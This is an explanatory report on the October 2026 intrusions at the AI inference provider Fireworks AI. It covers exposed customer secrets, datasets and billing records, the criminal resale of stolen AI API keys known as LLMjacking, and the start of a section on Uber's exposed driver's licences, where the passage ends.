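# The Fireworks AI security breaches of October 2026

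## What Fireworks AI does and what its customers entrust to it

Fireworks AI, a company in San Mateo, California, runs and trains AI models for other companies. Intruders broke into its systems twice in October 2026. Fireworks found the first intrusion on 6 October, and on 9 November it notified customers of a second, on 24 October, that had also reached their data (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). Greig also reports that Notion, a productivity software maker that used Fireworks to run models inside its product, then published a notice that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.

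Seven engineers, most of them from Meta, founded Fireworks AI in 2022. Its chief executive, Lin Qiao, had led the group at Meta that worked on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. According to *Fireworks AI*, Bordeaux's profile for the venture firm Contrary, the founders had noticed that many businesses could get a capable model but struggled to run it in a live product at an acceptable speed and price. Fireworks charged businesses to run models for them. It had about 1,000 corporate customers in July 2024 and more than 10,000 by November 2025, including Samsung, Verizon and DoorDash. It still had only about 200 employees in July 2026 and planned to have 600 by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *Fireworks raised $1.5bn on a bet that companies will build AI* (2026). The coding company Cursor once supplied about half of its revenue, though Qiao says the customer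 base is now broader.

Investors valued Fireworks at $552 million in July 2024, $4 billion in October 2025 and $17.5 billion in July 2026. Its backers include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The July 2026 round raised $1.505 billion. Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* reported annualized revenue of more than $1 billion.

Another funding round was under discussion when the breaches became public. On 21 October, Business Insider reported early talks at a valuation of $30 to $40 billion, roughly double the July figure, and Fireworks declined to comment, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *黄仁勋投的复旦女学霸，又要融资了！估值冲刺2688亿* (2026). The day after the November notice, people familiar with the matter still gave the same range, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). As of early December, no one had reported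 that the round had closed.

### Why companies pay an inference provider

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights has a copy of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access to the models' answers. The weights of open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are public, so other companies can download and adapt them.

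Running a trained model to answer requests, which engineers call inference, is harder than downloading it because it takes graphics processors (GPUs) and people to look after them. A company that runs its own models must buy or rent enough GPUs for its busiest hour and keep paying for them when demand is low. It also needs software that spreads requests across the machines, detects failures and reroutes traffic. An inference provider such as Fireworks does this for many customers at once, on its own or rented machines. It can process requests from different users together to keep the GPUs busy, and it can briefly store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it if another prompt starts the same way.

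Fireworks sells its service in two forms. In the "serverless" form, customers share machines and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. In the dedicated form, Fireworks reserves GPUs for one customer, who pays for the time. Bordeaux put the company's gross margin at about 50% in July 2025, so customers were paying roughly twice what it cost Fireworks to serve them.

The other alternative is to buy answers from a closed-model company. Fireworks claims its service costs a fifth to a tenth as much, though the saving will vary with the task. Speed also matters. According to Bordeaux, Notion cut the delay in some AI features from about two seconds to 350 milliseconds. However, the large cloud platforms also offer inference, and a company that already keeps its data at Amazon or Google can use it without adding a supplier. Avoiding a new supplier also has a security benefit,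 because each one is another place that may hold the company's data or passwords.

Fireworks sells more than raw inference. It also lets customers specialize models on their own proprietary data. The company handles over 40 trillion tokens a day, and by its own count more than 95% of them come from these specialized models. To get one, a customer has to give Fireworks the data used to train it, in addition to the prompts it would send for inference alone.

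### What one customer leaves behind

A hypothetical company, Tidewater, sells hotels a program for answering guests' emails. It opens an account at Fireworks and receives an API key, a string of characters that its program sends with every request. Fireworks identifies Tidewater by this key and bills it for every request that includes the key, so anyone who copies the key can run models at Tidewater's expense.

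Each request carries a prompt containing instructions, the guest's email and perhaps the details of a booking. Fireworks sends the model's reply back to Tidewater and records the number of tokens to charge for them. After a few months, Fireworks holds Tidewater's account details, invoices and payment history, even if it has kept none of the emails.

The replies turn out stiff, so Tidewater decides to train the model further on 50,000 old exchanges in which hotel staff wrote the answers. To use Fireworks' Managed Training service, Tidewater would upload these exchanges as a dataset to storage that Fireworks managed at Google Cloud. Fireworks' machines would then work through the dataset, adjusting the weights a little at each step. They would also save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights from which a job could restart after a fault. A maker of coding tools might instead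 upload agent traces, which are records of a coding agent's sessions. These include the prompts, the code and the output of every tool the agent used, and can reveal a good deal about the software the agent worked on.

Tidewater could also keep the dataset on its own computers by using the Training API, which connects a customer's own training program to Fireworks' GPUs. Tidewater would convert the text into tokens on its own computers and send them to Fireworks in batches. The batches still contain Tidewater's content, as Fireworks' *Secure Training* makes clear. Fireworks' machines discard the batches after processing them, so Fireworks does not store the dataset, though checkpoints and logs remain on its systems.

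Both routes were open in August 2026. Fireworks has since retired Managed Training and switched off dataset uploads, but it has not said when, so it is unclear whether uploads were still possible when the intruders got in.

Tidewater's last step is to improve the model by scoring its answers. It writes an evaluator, a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1, and training then pushes the model toward higher-scoring answers. An evaluator can also test a finished model on a set of tasks, which is called an evaluation job. Some checks are simple, such as whether a reply repeats the right arrival date. Judging politeness is harder, so the evaluator sends that question to an OpenAI model, which requires Tidewater's OpenAI key.

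That key is what programmers call a secret, a password, key or token that lets a program into another system. Tidewater enters it in its Fireworks account, and Fireworks passes it to the evaluator as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. This is good practice because the evaluator's author never has to write the key into the code. But any code that runs inside the evaluator can read the key, and Fireworks gives each evaluator every secret the customer has created in its account, whether or not the evaluator needs it.

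How long the rest stays at Fireworks depends on the service. The periods for training are those of August 2026.

| What the customer hands over or creates | Service | How long Fireworks keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Ordinary inference on open models | In memory during the request; parts of a prompt for several minutes if caching is on |
| Whole conversations | Responses API at its default setting | Up to 30 days |
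| Training dataset | Managed Training with upload | Until the customer deletes it |
| Answers the model wrote during trial and scoring | Managed Training | Until the customer asks for deletion |
| Partly trained weights | Managed Training and Training API | 30 days, or less on request |
| Logs of training jobs | Managed Training and Training API | 30 days, or less on request |

### What zero data retention covers

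Several providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers once they have served a request. Mistral's *Zero data retention* limits the promise to "stateless" requests, which need nothing stored after the answer is sent. This limit is hard to avoid, because a service that keeps track of a conversation or processes a large file overnight has to store some data.

In *Zero data retention*, Fireworks promises that prompts to open models and the models' answers will exist only in a machine's volatile working memory and never be written to disk unless the customer opts in. An earlier version of the policy, *Zero Data Retention*, gave the example of FireOptimizer, an advanced feature for which customers could agree to have their prompts logged. Fireworks always logs metadata, such as the number of tokens in a request.

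The promise does not cover two services. The Batch API, which processes many requests together, requires a stored dataset. The Responses API keeps the full conversation, including the user's prompts, the model's answers and the tools the model called, unless the programmer sets the "store" option to false. Fireworks may delete such a conversation much sooner than the 30-day limit, often within about an hour. Still, a programmer at Tidewater who chose the Responses API and kept its default settings would be storing guests' emails at Fireworks, perhaps while the sales staff assured hotels that the supplier kept nothing. Administrators of enterprise accounts can prevent this with a setting that rejects any request or job that would store content.

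Customers can most easily misread the promise of zero data retention where it concerns training. Fireworks says in its retention policy that all services other than the Responses API follow zero data retention. In its security overview, it goes further and describes an approach to training in which sensitive data "never persists on our platform". That description fits how the Training API handles datasets, but a dataset uploaded for Managed Training stayed until the customer removed it. Zero data retention also does not cover secrets or invoices, which Fireworks must keep to run customers' jobs and charge for them.

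### Secrets stored at Fireworks and keys to the customer's own storage

Fireworks stores Tidewater's OpenAI key, which gives access to Tidewater's account at OpenAI. A thief who uses the key looks like Tidewater to OpenAI. Fireworks can delete its copy of the key but can't cancel the key itself, because OpenAI issued it. Tidewater has to rotate the key by getting a new one from OpenAI and disabling the old one, so that the stolen copy stops working. A customer that has stored secrets for ten services has to do this for each one, and can only start once it knows of the theft.

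Giving Fireworks a key to Tidewater's own storage creates a different risk. If the 50,000 hotel exchanges are in an Amazon storage bucket, a container for files that a program can open with the right credential, Tidewater could let Fireworks read them there instead of uploading a copy. Fireworks' *Bring Your Own Bucket (BYOB)* recommended this arrangement to customers with strict rules about their data. Someone who got hold of this access would appear to Amazon to be Fireworks, which Tidewater had authorized, and could read whatever Fireworks was allowed to read. The data would be taken from Tidewater's storage, so Fireworks' retention policy would make no difference, even if Fireworks had never kept a copy.

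Customers could give Fireworks this access at Amazon in two ways. Fireworks recommended federation, which doesn't require the customer to hand over a lasting key. Tidewater creates a role in its Amazon account that can read the bucket, and allows it to be used only if the caller is Fireworks' identity at Google and the caller's token names Tidewater's Fireworks account. When a training job starts, Fireworks presents a fresh token from Google, Amazon checks both conditions, and the job gets temporary access. The token soon expires, so a thief gains little by copying it, but an intruder who could act as Fireworks from inside its systems might still obtain new ones.

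The other way was for Tidewater to create a static, long-lived Amazon key and save it at Fireworks as a secret, alongside its OpenAI key. Such a key works from any computer until somebody rotates it, and it gives access to everything Tidewater permitted, which may be more than one bucket. Fireworks advised customers who used this method to rotate their keys regularly. Fireworks supported Amazon and Microsoft buckets only for training datasets, so an evaluation job that had to read files from one would have needed its own credential, and a stored secret was the obvious place to put it.

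Customers using Google's buckets gave read access directly to Fireworks' service accounts, which are identities for programs. These customers had no token naming their own account to check. Instead, when a customer registered a dataset, Fireworks verified that the bucket's permissions included that customer's account. This check protects customers from one another as long as Fireworks' own systems are sound.

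Fireworks has retired Managed Training, but it tells former users that the permissions they granted on their buckets stay active until they remove them.

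## The two intrusions of October and the notice of 9 November

Most public knowledge of the intrusions comes from two bulletins by Fireworks. The company published the first on 9 October, three days after it found the first intrusion, and an update on 9 November, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). Reporters have added a detail from an unnamed source, and Uber, Cursor and Notion have each described their own losses.

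### Internal credentials and evaluation jobs

On 6 October, Fireworks found that an outsider was using its internal credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that a company's staff and programs use to run its service. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer Marc David (2026), summarizes the first bulletin as saying that the intruder had used the credentials to reach environment variables for evaluation jobs in what Fireworks called a limited number of customer accounts. Some of those variables held API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets.

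These keys would have worked as soon as the intruder read them, because an evaluation job needs the original key. Tidewater's evaluator has to send OpenAI the key itself, so Fireworks can encrypt the stored copy, but its systems must be able to decrypt it whenever a job starts. Fireworks can't use the irreversible scrambling that websites can use for stored passwords, which works because a website only has to check whether a password matches.

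The evaluator therefore receives the key as ordinary text and attaches it to each request it sends to OpenAI.

An intruder with Fireworks' internal credentials might get the key in several ways. If the credentials give access to stored secrets, the intruder can request the decrypted key just as Fireworks' own software does. If they give access to running jobs, the intruder can open a session inside one and list its environment variables with a single command. The key might also appear in the job's saved configuration. It isn't publicly known which of these happened.

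The security company Brandefense describes the same weakness in LiteLLM, a program that companies use to pass requests to many model providers. A production copy may hold a key for each provider, plus database passwords. An attacker who can run code in that program gets all of them without breaking into another machine or gaining higher privileges.

The thief can now use Tidewater's key from any computer, unless Tidewater has restricted where it can be used. OpenAI doesn't ask for a password or a code from someone's phone, because programs have to use API keys with no person present. The thief can usually identify the service from the variable's name, perhaps OPENAI_API_KEY. Because each evaluator receives all of the customer's secrets, the thief could also get the key to Tidewater's storage bucket from the same job.

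Other companies that test AI models have had similar thefts. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one at Comet, which makes the evaluation platform Opik. Between 24 and 26 October, an intruder used an API key from an inactive user account without administrator rights to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces, and obtained 29 keys. Earlier in 2026, intruders breached Braintrust, another evaluation platform. Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that Braintrust had probably stored AI providers' keys for companies including Dropbox, Stripe and Notion. He called such tools "credential warehouses" and said they were now a prime target.

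In its first bulletin, three days into its investigation, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. This could mean that investigators had checked complete records and found nothing, or that they had not finished looking. Customers had good reason to ask what else the intruder could reach with credentials that gave access to their secrets.

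Customers checking their OpenAI accounts for misuse also needed to know when the theft began, and 6 October was only the day Fireworks noticed it. Without an earlier date, the safest course was to check back to the day they gave Fireworks the key.

### From the cloud provider to the development machines

Fireworks kept some of its research and development machines at an outside cloud provider, which had its own security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran what Fireworks called an unauthorized workload. According to the November notice, which Greig quotes, this "led to additional customer data impact".

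A company that rents a machine chooses what runs on it, but the provider still controls the machine itself. Providers use management systems to start, stop, copy and repair their customers' machines. An intruder with administrator access to such a system may be able to do the same without knowing any of the customers' passwords.

One method is to copy a machine's disk and read it somewhere else. Another is to restart the machine in recovery mode, add a new login and restart it normally. Many providers also offer a remote console, which works like the machine's own keyboard. If the tenant rents a virtual machine, one of several that share a physical computer, the provider's software runs beneath the tenant's operating system and may be able to read the virtual machine's memory.

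Encryption helps only in part. If the tenant encrypts the disk and keeps the key elsewhere, a copied disk is useless. But a running machine needs the key in memory to read its own files, so an intruder who gets into it can read them too. Some hardware can also encrypt a machine's memory so that the provider can't read it, but the tenant has to choose that hardware and set it up.

Fireworks has not explained which method the intruder used, or whether the provider's systems simply held a login for Fireworks' machines.

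Once on a development machine, the intruder could run programs, or "workloads", with that machine's permissions. A workload can be anything from a short script that copies files to a large AI model. A storage system that accepts requests from the machine will normally accept them from the intruder's program too. Engineers often give development machines wide access so that they can test new software on realistic data.

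The workload exposed customer data, so the development machines must have either held some of it or had access to it. Stricter separation between research and customer systems might have limited the second intrusion to Fireworks' own experiments. DoNews raises the same concern about separating research and business networks.

Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and completed its emergency response the same day, DoNews reports. It has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October, but this does not cover the development machines, where the second intrusion took place.

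The only public figure for the size of the second intrusion comes from an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data. Claims Journal carried the Bloomberg story. The number of files is a poor guide to how many people or companies the breach affected, because Tidewater, for example, could store its 50,000 hotel exchanges in one file or in 50,000.

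### The data Fireworks lost

The November notice listed more kinds of data than the first bulletin. DoNews gives the most detailed version of the list, which begins with metadata about the resources in customers' accounts, such as identifiers, names, descriptions and creation dates. Even a name can be useful to a thief, who could tell what a dataset called "guest-emails-2025" contains without opening it.

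The intruders also reached addresses, invoices, account balances and records of how customers had used their computing credits. Greig also lists payment history. A fraudster could use a real invoice to write a convincing demand for payment. Someone who wanted to run models at another company's expense might also use the balances and credit records to choose which accounts to target.

The intruders accessed secrets, parts of datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited set of accounts. The number of these accounts is not public.

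A customer can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, but it can't do the same for a stolen dataset. If a thief copied Tidewater's hotel exchanges, the thief would still have the guests' names and bookings.

The weights Fireworks called "incomplete" may have been checkpoints from unfinished training, which can often run as working models, or files with missing parts, which might not run at all. Fireworks' customers mostly start from public models, which a thief could download, so the only new thing in a stolen checkpoint would usually be what the customer's training had added so far.

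Fireworks said that the intruders did not get payment card numbers, because it does not store them. It also found no impact on its inference service, its Training SDK (a software kit for programming training jobs) or a product called Nexus, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). Fireworks said that these services use zero data retention by default and that it had no evidence of a leak of prompts, answers or other inference traffic.

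The claim about card numbers is the stronger of these, because Fireworks never stored the numbers and intruders couldn't have copied them from its systems. Zero data retention similarly protects old prompts. However, an intruder on an inference machine could still read prompts in memory while the machine processes them. To know whether this happened, customers have to rely on Fireworks' records of who entered its machines.

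Conversations could have been exposed even if inference traffic was safe, because customers can also store conversations as datasets. The data that Fireworks returned to Notion on 8 November contained chat transcripts, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

The list also covers only what Fireworks held, so a customer may have lost more than the notice described. A thief who used a stolen key to read a customer's Amazon bucket would leave traces in the customer's Amazon records, which Fireworks' investigators might never see. Uber and Cursor both say they lost data from storage they had opened to Fireworks.

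### Which intrusion exposed which data

Accounts of the November notice divide the data between the two intrusions in different ways.

| Account | First intrusion | Second intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | Account and billing information; for some accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models | Tens of thousands of files, some with customer data |
| David | Account and billing information; for some accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete weights | More customer data, of unspecified kinds |
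| Greig | Account and billing information, secrets | Internal Fireworks data, billing records, datasets and other AI-related data |
| DoNews | Secrets | A wider range of customer data |

Bot Mutiny's version is close to David's. Greig's differs most, but he may have meant the list that follows his description of the second intrusion to cover both. Fireworks' phrase "additional customer data impact" is consistent with the first intrusion having exposed a good deal, but equally consistent with its having exposed only secrets and billing records. Most likely, the first intrusion exposed datasets and incomplete weights and the second exposed more data of some kind, but this remains unsettled.

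How to judge the first bulletin depends on when the intruder reached datasets and models. If this happened in the first intrusion, Fireworks' investigators had missed it when the company said on 9 October that it had no evidence of such access. If it happened only in the second intrusion, two weeks after that statement, the statement may have been correct when the company made it.

Whether the second intrusion also exposed secrets matters to customers who acted on the first warning, too. Suppose Tidewater replaced its OpenAI key on 10 October and stored the new one at Fireworks. The new key would be safe from a thief who had copied secrets only before that date, but if the second intrusion exposed secrets as well, Tidewater would have to replace the key again. Fireworks said it was telling each affected customer what had happened to its data and what to do, so those customers may know more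 than the public.

Even these individual notices changed as the investigation went on. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, in which Notion found only synthetic test data. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached customer data, and it confirmed the final dataset on 8 November. In its 9 November notice, Fireworks said it might still find further effects.

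### What Fireworks changed

Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and reported the matter to law enforcement. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and service accounts. It also removed unnecessary access rights from accounts and took steps to stop the attackers from creating their own credentials.

That last measure addresses a common problem after a break-in. An intruder with enough access can create a new key or account and keep using it after the company cancels the stolen one. Fireworks has not said that this happened. The removal of unneeded rights suggests that some accounts had more access than they needed, though companies often remove such rights as a precaution after a breach.

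Fireworks also isolated the affected systems and restricted network connections between its machines, so that an intruder on one would find it harder to reach another. It tightened access to its storage and analytics systems, strengthened its logging, and preserved records for the investigation. Staff now monitor the systems around the clock.

Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch inference and training. It moved training jobs in its Fireworks Lab product to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection. The Training SDK stayed available.

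The suspension suggests that customers could still upload datasets when the intruders got in. This would otherwise be unclear, because Fireworks later retired Managed Training. Fireworks called the suspension temporary, and it is not known whether the breaches led to the retirement.

None of these repairs could cancel the keys that other companies had issued, so customers still had to rotate those themselves. David's timeline suggests that a thief can act quickly, since Uber dates the access to its data to 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the first intrusion and began to contain it.

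Fireworks promised more notices as the investigation continued. No later bulletin appears to have followed by early December.

### How the intruders got in, and whether they were the same group

Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder obtained the company's internal credentials. An employee might have typed a password into a fake login page, malicious software might have copied a key from a laptop, or a programmer might have left a key in a file that outsiders could read. Each would require a different fix. For example, replacing a stolen key does little good if the malicious software that copied it is still on the laptop.

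Fireworks has not named the cloud provider either. The provider's other customers have reason to want the name, because whoever reached Fireworks' machines through the provider may have been able to reach theirs too. The provider may have warned them privately.

Fireworks attributes the attacks to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models. Greig describes the group as well known, but Fireworks has not publicly named it. Bot Mutiny could not check the attribution and points out that it is Fireworks' own claim. Investigators may have good evidence, such as network addresses or tools seen in earlier attacks, but the public has not seen it.

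The accounts also disagree about whether this group was behind both intrusions. DoNews describes them as two stages of one attack. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks' evidence linked a criminal group to the early October incident, and that the company did not say who was responsible for the later one. Greig quotes Fireworks as writing that "the unauthorized third party" had reached its development machines on 24 October. That phrase might refer to the intruder from early October, or only to whoever had broken into the cloud provider the day before.

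One intrusion could plausibly have led to the other, since someone inside Fireworks' systems could have learned which provider hosted its research machines or found a login for that provider. But there is no public evidence of either, and attackers who broke into the provider for other reasons could have found Fireworks among its tenants by chance. If two groups were involved, each may hold a different part of the customers' data, and Fireworks' account of the first group's motive might not apply to the second.

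## The trade in stolen access to AI models

DoNews reports that Fireworks said the criminals behind the first intrusion wanted keys to AI models, which they could use to sell access through underground services. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after "large language model", the type of AI model that reads and writes text. A thief takes a company's key, other people pay to run models with it, and the AI provider bills the company.

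### How LLMjacking grew

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024. In the first cases, thieves used stolen cloud credentials to reach models hosted by the big cloud providers, according to Hackread's *New LLMjacking Attack Lets Hackers Hijack AI Models for Profit*. The thieves ran only models the victim had already switched on. Sysdig later found thieves switching on models themselves, CyberInsider reports, so even a company that had never used AI could receive a large AI bill. On 11 July 2024 alone, Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It estimated that a victim could be charged over $100,000 a day if the thief used Claude 3 Opus, then one of Anthropic's most expensive models.

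By early 2026, sellers were offering stolen access on Telegram and Discord, according to Morin's Sysdig post *LLMjacking*. In one scheme, which researchers named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, sellers searched the internet for AI systems that their owners had left open to anyone, with no key required. They checked how good the systems' answers were and then sold access at a discount.

### From thief to subscriber

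On 2 November 2026, a week before the November notice, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a study of the trade, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). Its evidence comes largely from break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during the year. The victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and worked in finance, retail, technology and transportation. The cases involved several cloud and AI providers, not just Google, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026).

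Companies rarely call in Mandiant over a small bill, so its cases are weak evidence of what a typical victim loses or how many victims there are. They are still good evidence of how the trade works and how large the losses can get.

The thieves most often gained access with stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Some found keys that programmers had left in public code. One group set up a fake sign-up page for a club of AI users, and visitors who followed its instructions gave the group access to their accounts.

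Google found that the people who steal access to AI models are often not the ones who sell it to the public. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes the sellers' services, which Google calls "LLM mixers". A mixer collects stolen access from many victims and sells it to subscribers. When a subscriber sends a request, the mixer uses a stolen key to pass it to an AI provider, then returns the answer. If a victim cancels one key, the mixer can use another, and the subscriber may not notice.

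A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google concludes that Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The price alone doesn't prove this, since a reseller could share one legitimate account among several subscribers or secretly substitute a cheaper model. But Google also found a thief supplying Jet Night with stolen keys, which is much stronger evidence.

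Jet Night has announced several outages on its Telegram channel. They probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and canceled their keys. A mixer's keys can stop working at any time, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. Thieves could get many at once by stealing from a company that stores keys for thousands of customers.

Some subscribers may only want a cheaper AI service, but others are criminals themselves. TechRadar describes a fraudster who used Google's Gemini to write posts for a Telegram channel of about 17,000 Trump supporters, and avoided paying by using 73 API keys that were probably stolen. Stolen access also helps hide such a buyer's identity, because the AI provider sees the victim's account instead of the buyer's.

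A third kind of buyer may want to train models through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a powerful model and trains a smaller one to imitate the answers. This takes so many requests that the cost can be a serious obstacle, which a stolen key removes.

### Why the victim pays, and how much

OpenAI can't easily tell whether Tidewater or a thief is using Tidewater's key, so it bills Tidewater for the thief's use. Tidewater may not find out until it checks its usage or receives an alert.

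Thieves can run up charges faster with a stolen AI key than through cryptojacking, an older crime that uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The cost of cryptojacking builds up gradually because a hijacked computer can work only as fast as its own processor. With a stolen AI key, a thief can send thousands of requests at once to a provider's fleet of GPUs, up to the account's limit. Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and the total at some organizations reached $1 million before they cut off access.

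Suppose a leading model costs $10 per million tokens, counting prompts and answers together. This is a round number, not any company's actual price. Running up $100,000 in charges in a day would then take 10 billion tokens. A reseller who sold those tokens at 60% off, or $4 per million, would take in $40,000.

Unlimited plans bring in much less. Jet Night charges $60 a month, or about $2 a day. If 1,000 subscribers shared the 10 billion tokens, each would use 10 million, which would cost $100 at the full price. The reseller would take in $2,000 that day and the victim would owe $100,000. The difference doesn't matter to the reseller, because someone else is paying for the computing.

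In the worst case Markovic describes, the thief supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,000 monthly plans to take in that much. The requests cost almost $2 each on average, enough at the assumed price for nearly 200,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel. They probably came from automated programs, such as coding agents that reread large amounts of code, rather than from people typing questions.

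The hosting company or AI provider may end up paying for usage charged to a stolen key. On 20 and 21 October, intruders took customers' AI keys from Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, and thieves ran up about $740,000 in charges. Railway is asking the AI providers for refunds and has promised to cover whatever they refuse, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. A provider that grants a refund still has to pay for the computing. At a gross margin of 50%, roughly what Fireworks had in 2025, the computing behind a $100,000 refund would cost the provider about $50,000.

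### Why thieves target companies like Fireworks

An inference provider has two things a reseller can use. The first is its GPUs, which already run popular models around the clock. An intruder with the right internal credentials might be able to run models on them without stealing any customer's key. Google lists the use of victims' GPUs among the ways these groups make money.

Fireworks mostly runs open-weight models, though, which are cheap. It earns more than $1 billion a year and processes 40 trillion tokens a day, which is roughly 7 cents per million tokens. This is a crude average that includes large customers with special prices. Jet Night advertises the most advanced models, many of which are available only from closed-model companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

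The first intruder may have found customers' keys to those companies among the secrets for evaluation jobs. The keys were probably worth more to a reseller than Fireworks' own computing capacity.

Thieves have targeted the same kind of storage elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) studied an attack on a copy of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many model providers. The intruder first collected the keys in the program's environment variables, along with its master key and database credentials.

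Several companies that run software for other businesses suffered similar thefts that autumn. Railway's intruder exploited a previously unknown flaw in the machines that prepare customers' applications, and eventually decrypted some of the customers' stored environment variables. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) puts the number of workspaces affected at no more than about 100,000, or 1.85% of the total. Railway's engineers discovered the intruder six and a half hours after the break-in began, but did not remove the intruder until the next morning.

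Northflank, another hosting company, told customers on 30 October to assume that an intruder had decrypted all their environment variables. Customers reported unauthorized use of their AI keys the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connects this wave of break-ins to the theft of AI keys.

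On 21 October, Railway's chief executive described its breach as "part of a series of attacks recently targeting platform companies" that aimed to compromise inference providers (Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*). Cooper did not name the other companies. Railway had asked the inference providers to cancel its customers' keys, so Cooper may have meant misuse of the providers' services rather than break-ins at the providers. The pattern makes Fireworks' account of its intruders more plausible, but it doesn't show that the same group was responsible.

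### How well resale explains the Fireworks thefts

Resale was probably the main motive for the first intrusion. The intruder went to a place where customers kept keys, at a time when other thieves were raiding similar companies for AI keys. The theft of account balances and credit records is also consistent with resale.

No Fireworks customer appears to have publicly reported fraudulent AI charges by early December, although Railway and Northflank customers found unauthorized AI use after the breaches at those companies. Uber, Cursor and Notion reported lost data instead. Fireworks may have stopped the misuse early, or the victims may have settled the bills privately with their AI providers.

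Resale also doesn't directly explain why anyone would copy datasets and incomplete weights. A mixer's subscribers want a well-known model and would have little use for one Tidewater trained to answer hotel emails. A mixer would also have no use for the driver's license data Uber lost.

#### A search for more keys

The intruders may have taken some of the data because it could contain other keys. In Google's cases, intruders copied a company's code and searched its databases for more credentials. According to David, Cursor says the agent traces it lost contained credentials that someone used to tamper with a programming extension. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into its AI chat.

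This would explain the theft of traces and chats without a second motive. It is a less convincing explanation for the weights, because a thief can't search them for passwords. It might still account for Uber's data if the intruder was trying every stored key to see what it gave access to.

#### Opportunism

An intruder may also take whatever is within reach and work out its value later. After the Railway breach, thieves emptied more than 200 cryptocurrency addresses of about $371,000. The security researcher Taylor Monahan linked these losses to keys stored at Railway (Stone, *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets*, 2026), though Railway had not confirmed the link. Railway's investigators thought the intruder had probably come for AI keys and keys to Railway's own platform (EconoTimes, *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed*, 2026).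 If Monahan is right, a theft of AI keys also led to the theft of cryptocurrency, either by the same thieves or by someone who bought the keys.

At Fireworks, the best evidence of opportunism is that the first set of Notion data found to be affected contained only synthetic test data. A thief choosing files carefully would have had little reason to take it. The incomplete weights might also point to hurried copying, if "incomplete" means that parts of the files were missing.

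There may also be buyers for such material. Google had warned in September that attackers were going after companies' proprietary AI assets as well as paid AI access, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Someone training a model might want another company's datasets or agent traces for the same reason they might buy stolen access for distillation. There is no public evidence that anyone has sold the data from Fireworks.

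#### Extortion

Driver's licenses, private chats and invoices are useful for extortion because a company may pay to keep them from being published. The reported talks about a new funding round could also have made Fireworks look like a promising target. No ransom demand appears to have become public by early December, but this is only weak evidence against extortion, since companies often keep such demands private and criminals can wait before making them.

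#### A second group

The thieves may have sold their access, or information about Fireworks' systems, to someone who wanted the data. Google found that thieves and mixers divide the work between them, which makes such a sale plausible. A sale would also be consistent with Claims Journal's observation that Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the later intrusion.

The route of the second intrusion makes this somewhat less likely. A buyer of access to Fireworks would probably have used Fireworks' own credentials, but the second intruder came through the cloud provider. Fireworks had been replacing credentials since early October, so a buyer might have found the old ones no longer worked. Alternatively, the buyer could have bought access to the cloud provider and found Fireworks' machines there.

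Fireworks has not said what the intruder ran on those machines. A program that answered requests from paying strangers would suggest LLMjacking, while one that only searched for files and copied them would suggest that the intruder wanted data.

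## Uber: driver's licences read with the vendor's own credentials

On 7 October 2026, the day after Fireworks found the first intrusion, someone used credentials stolen from Fireworks to read files in Uber's cloud storage. The files held the driver's licenses of people who drive or deliver for Uber. Uber later told the Texas authorities that the theft affected 149,346 people in the United States.

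Most of what is known comes from Uber's notices to state attorneys general. Uber did not name the vendor in its California notice, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks on 13 November and Uber confirmed this, as Stan reported in *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (2026).

### The storage Uber built for Fireworks

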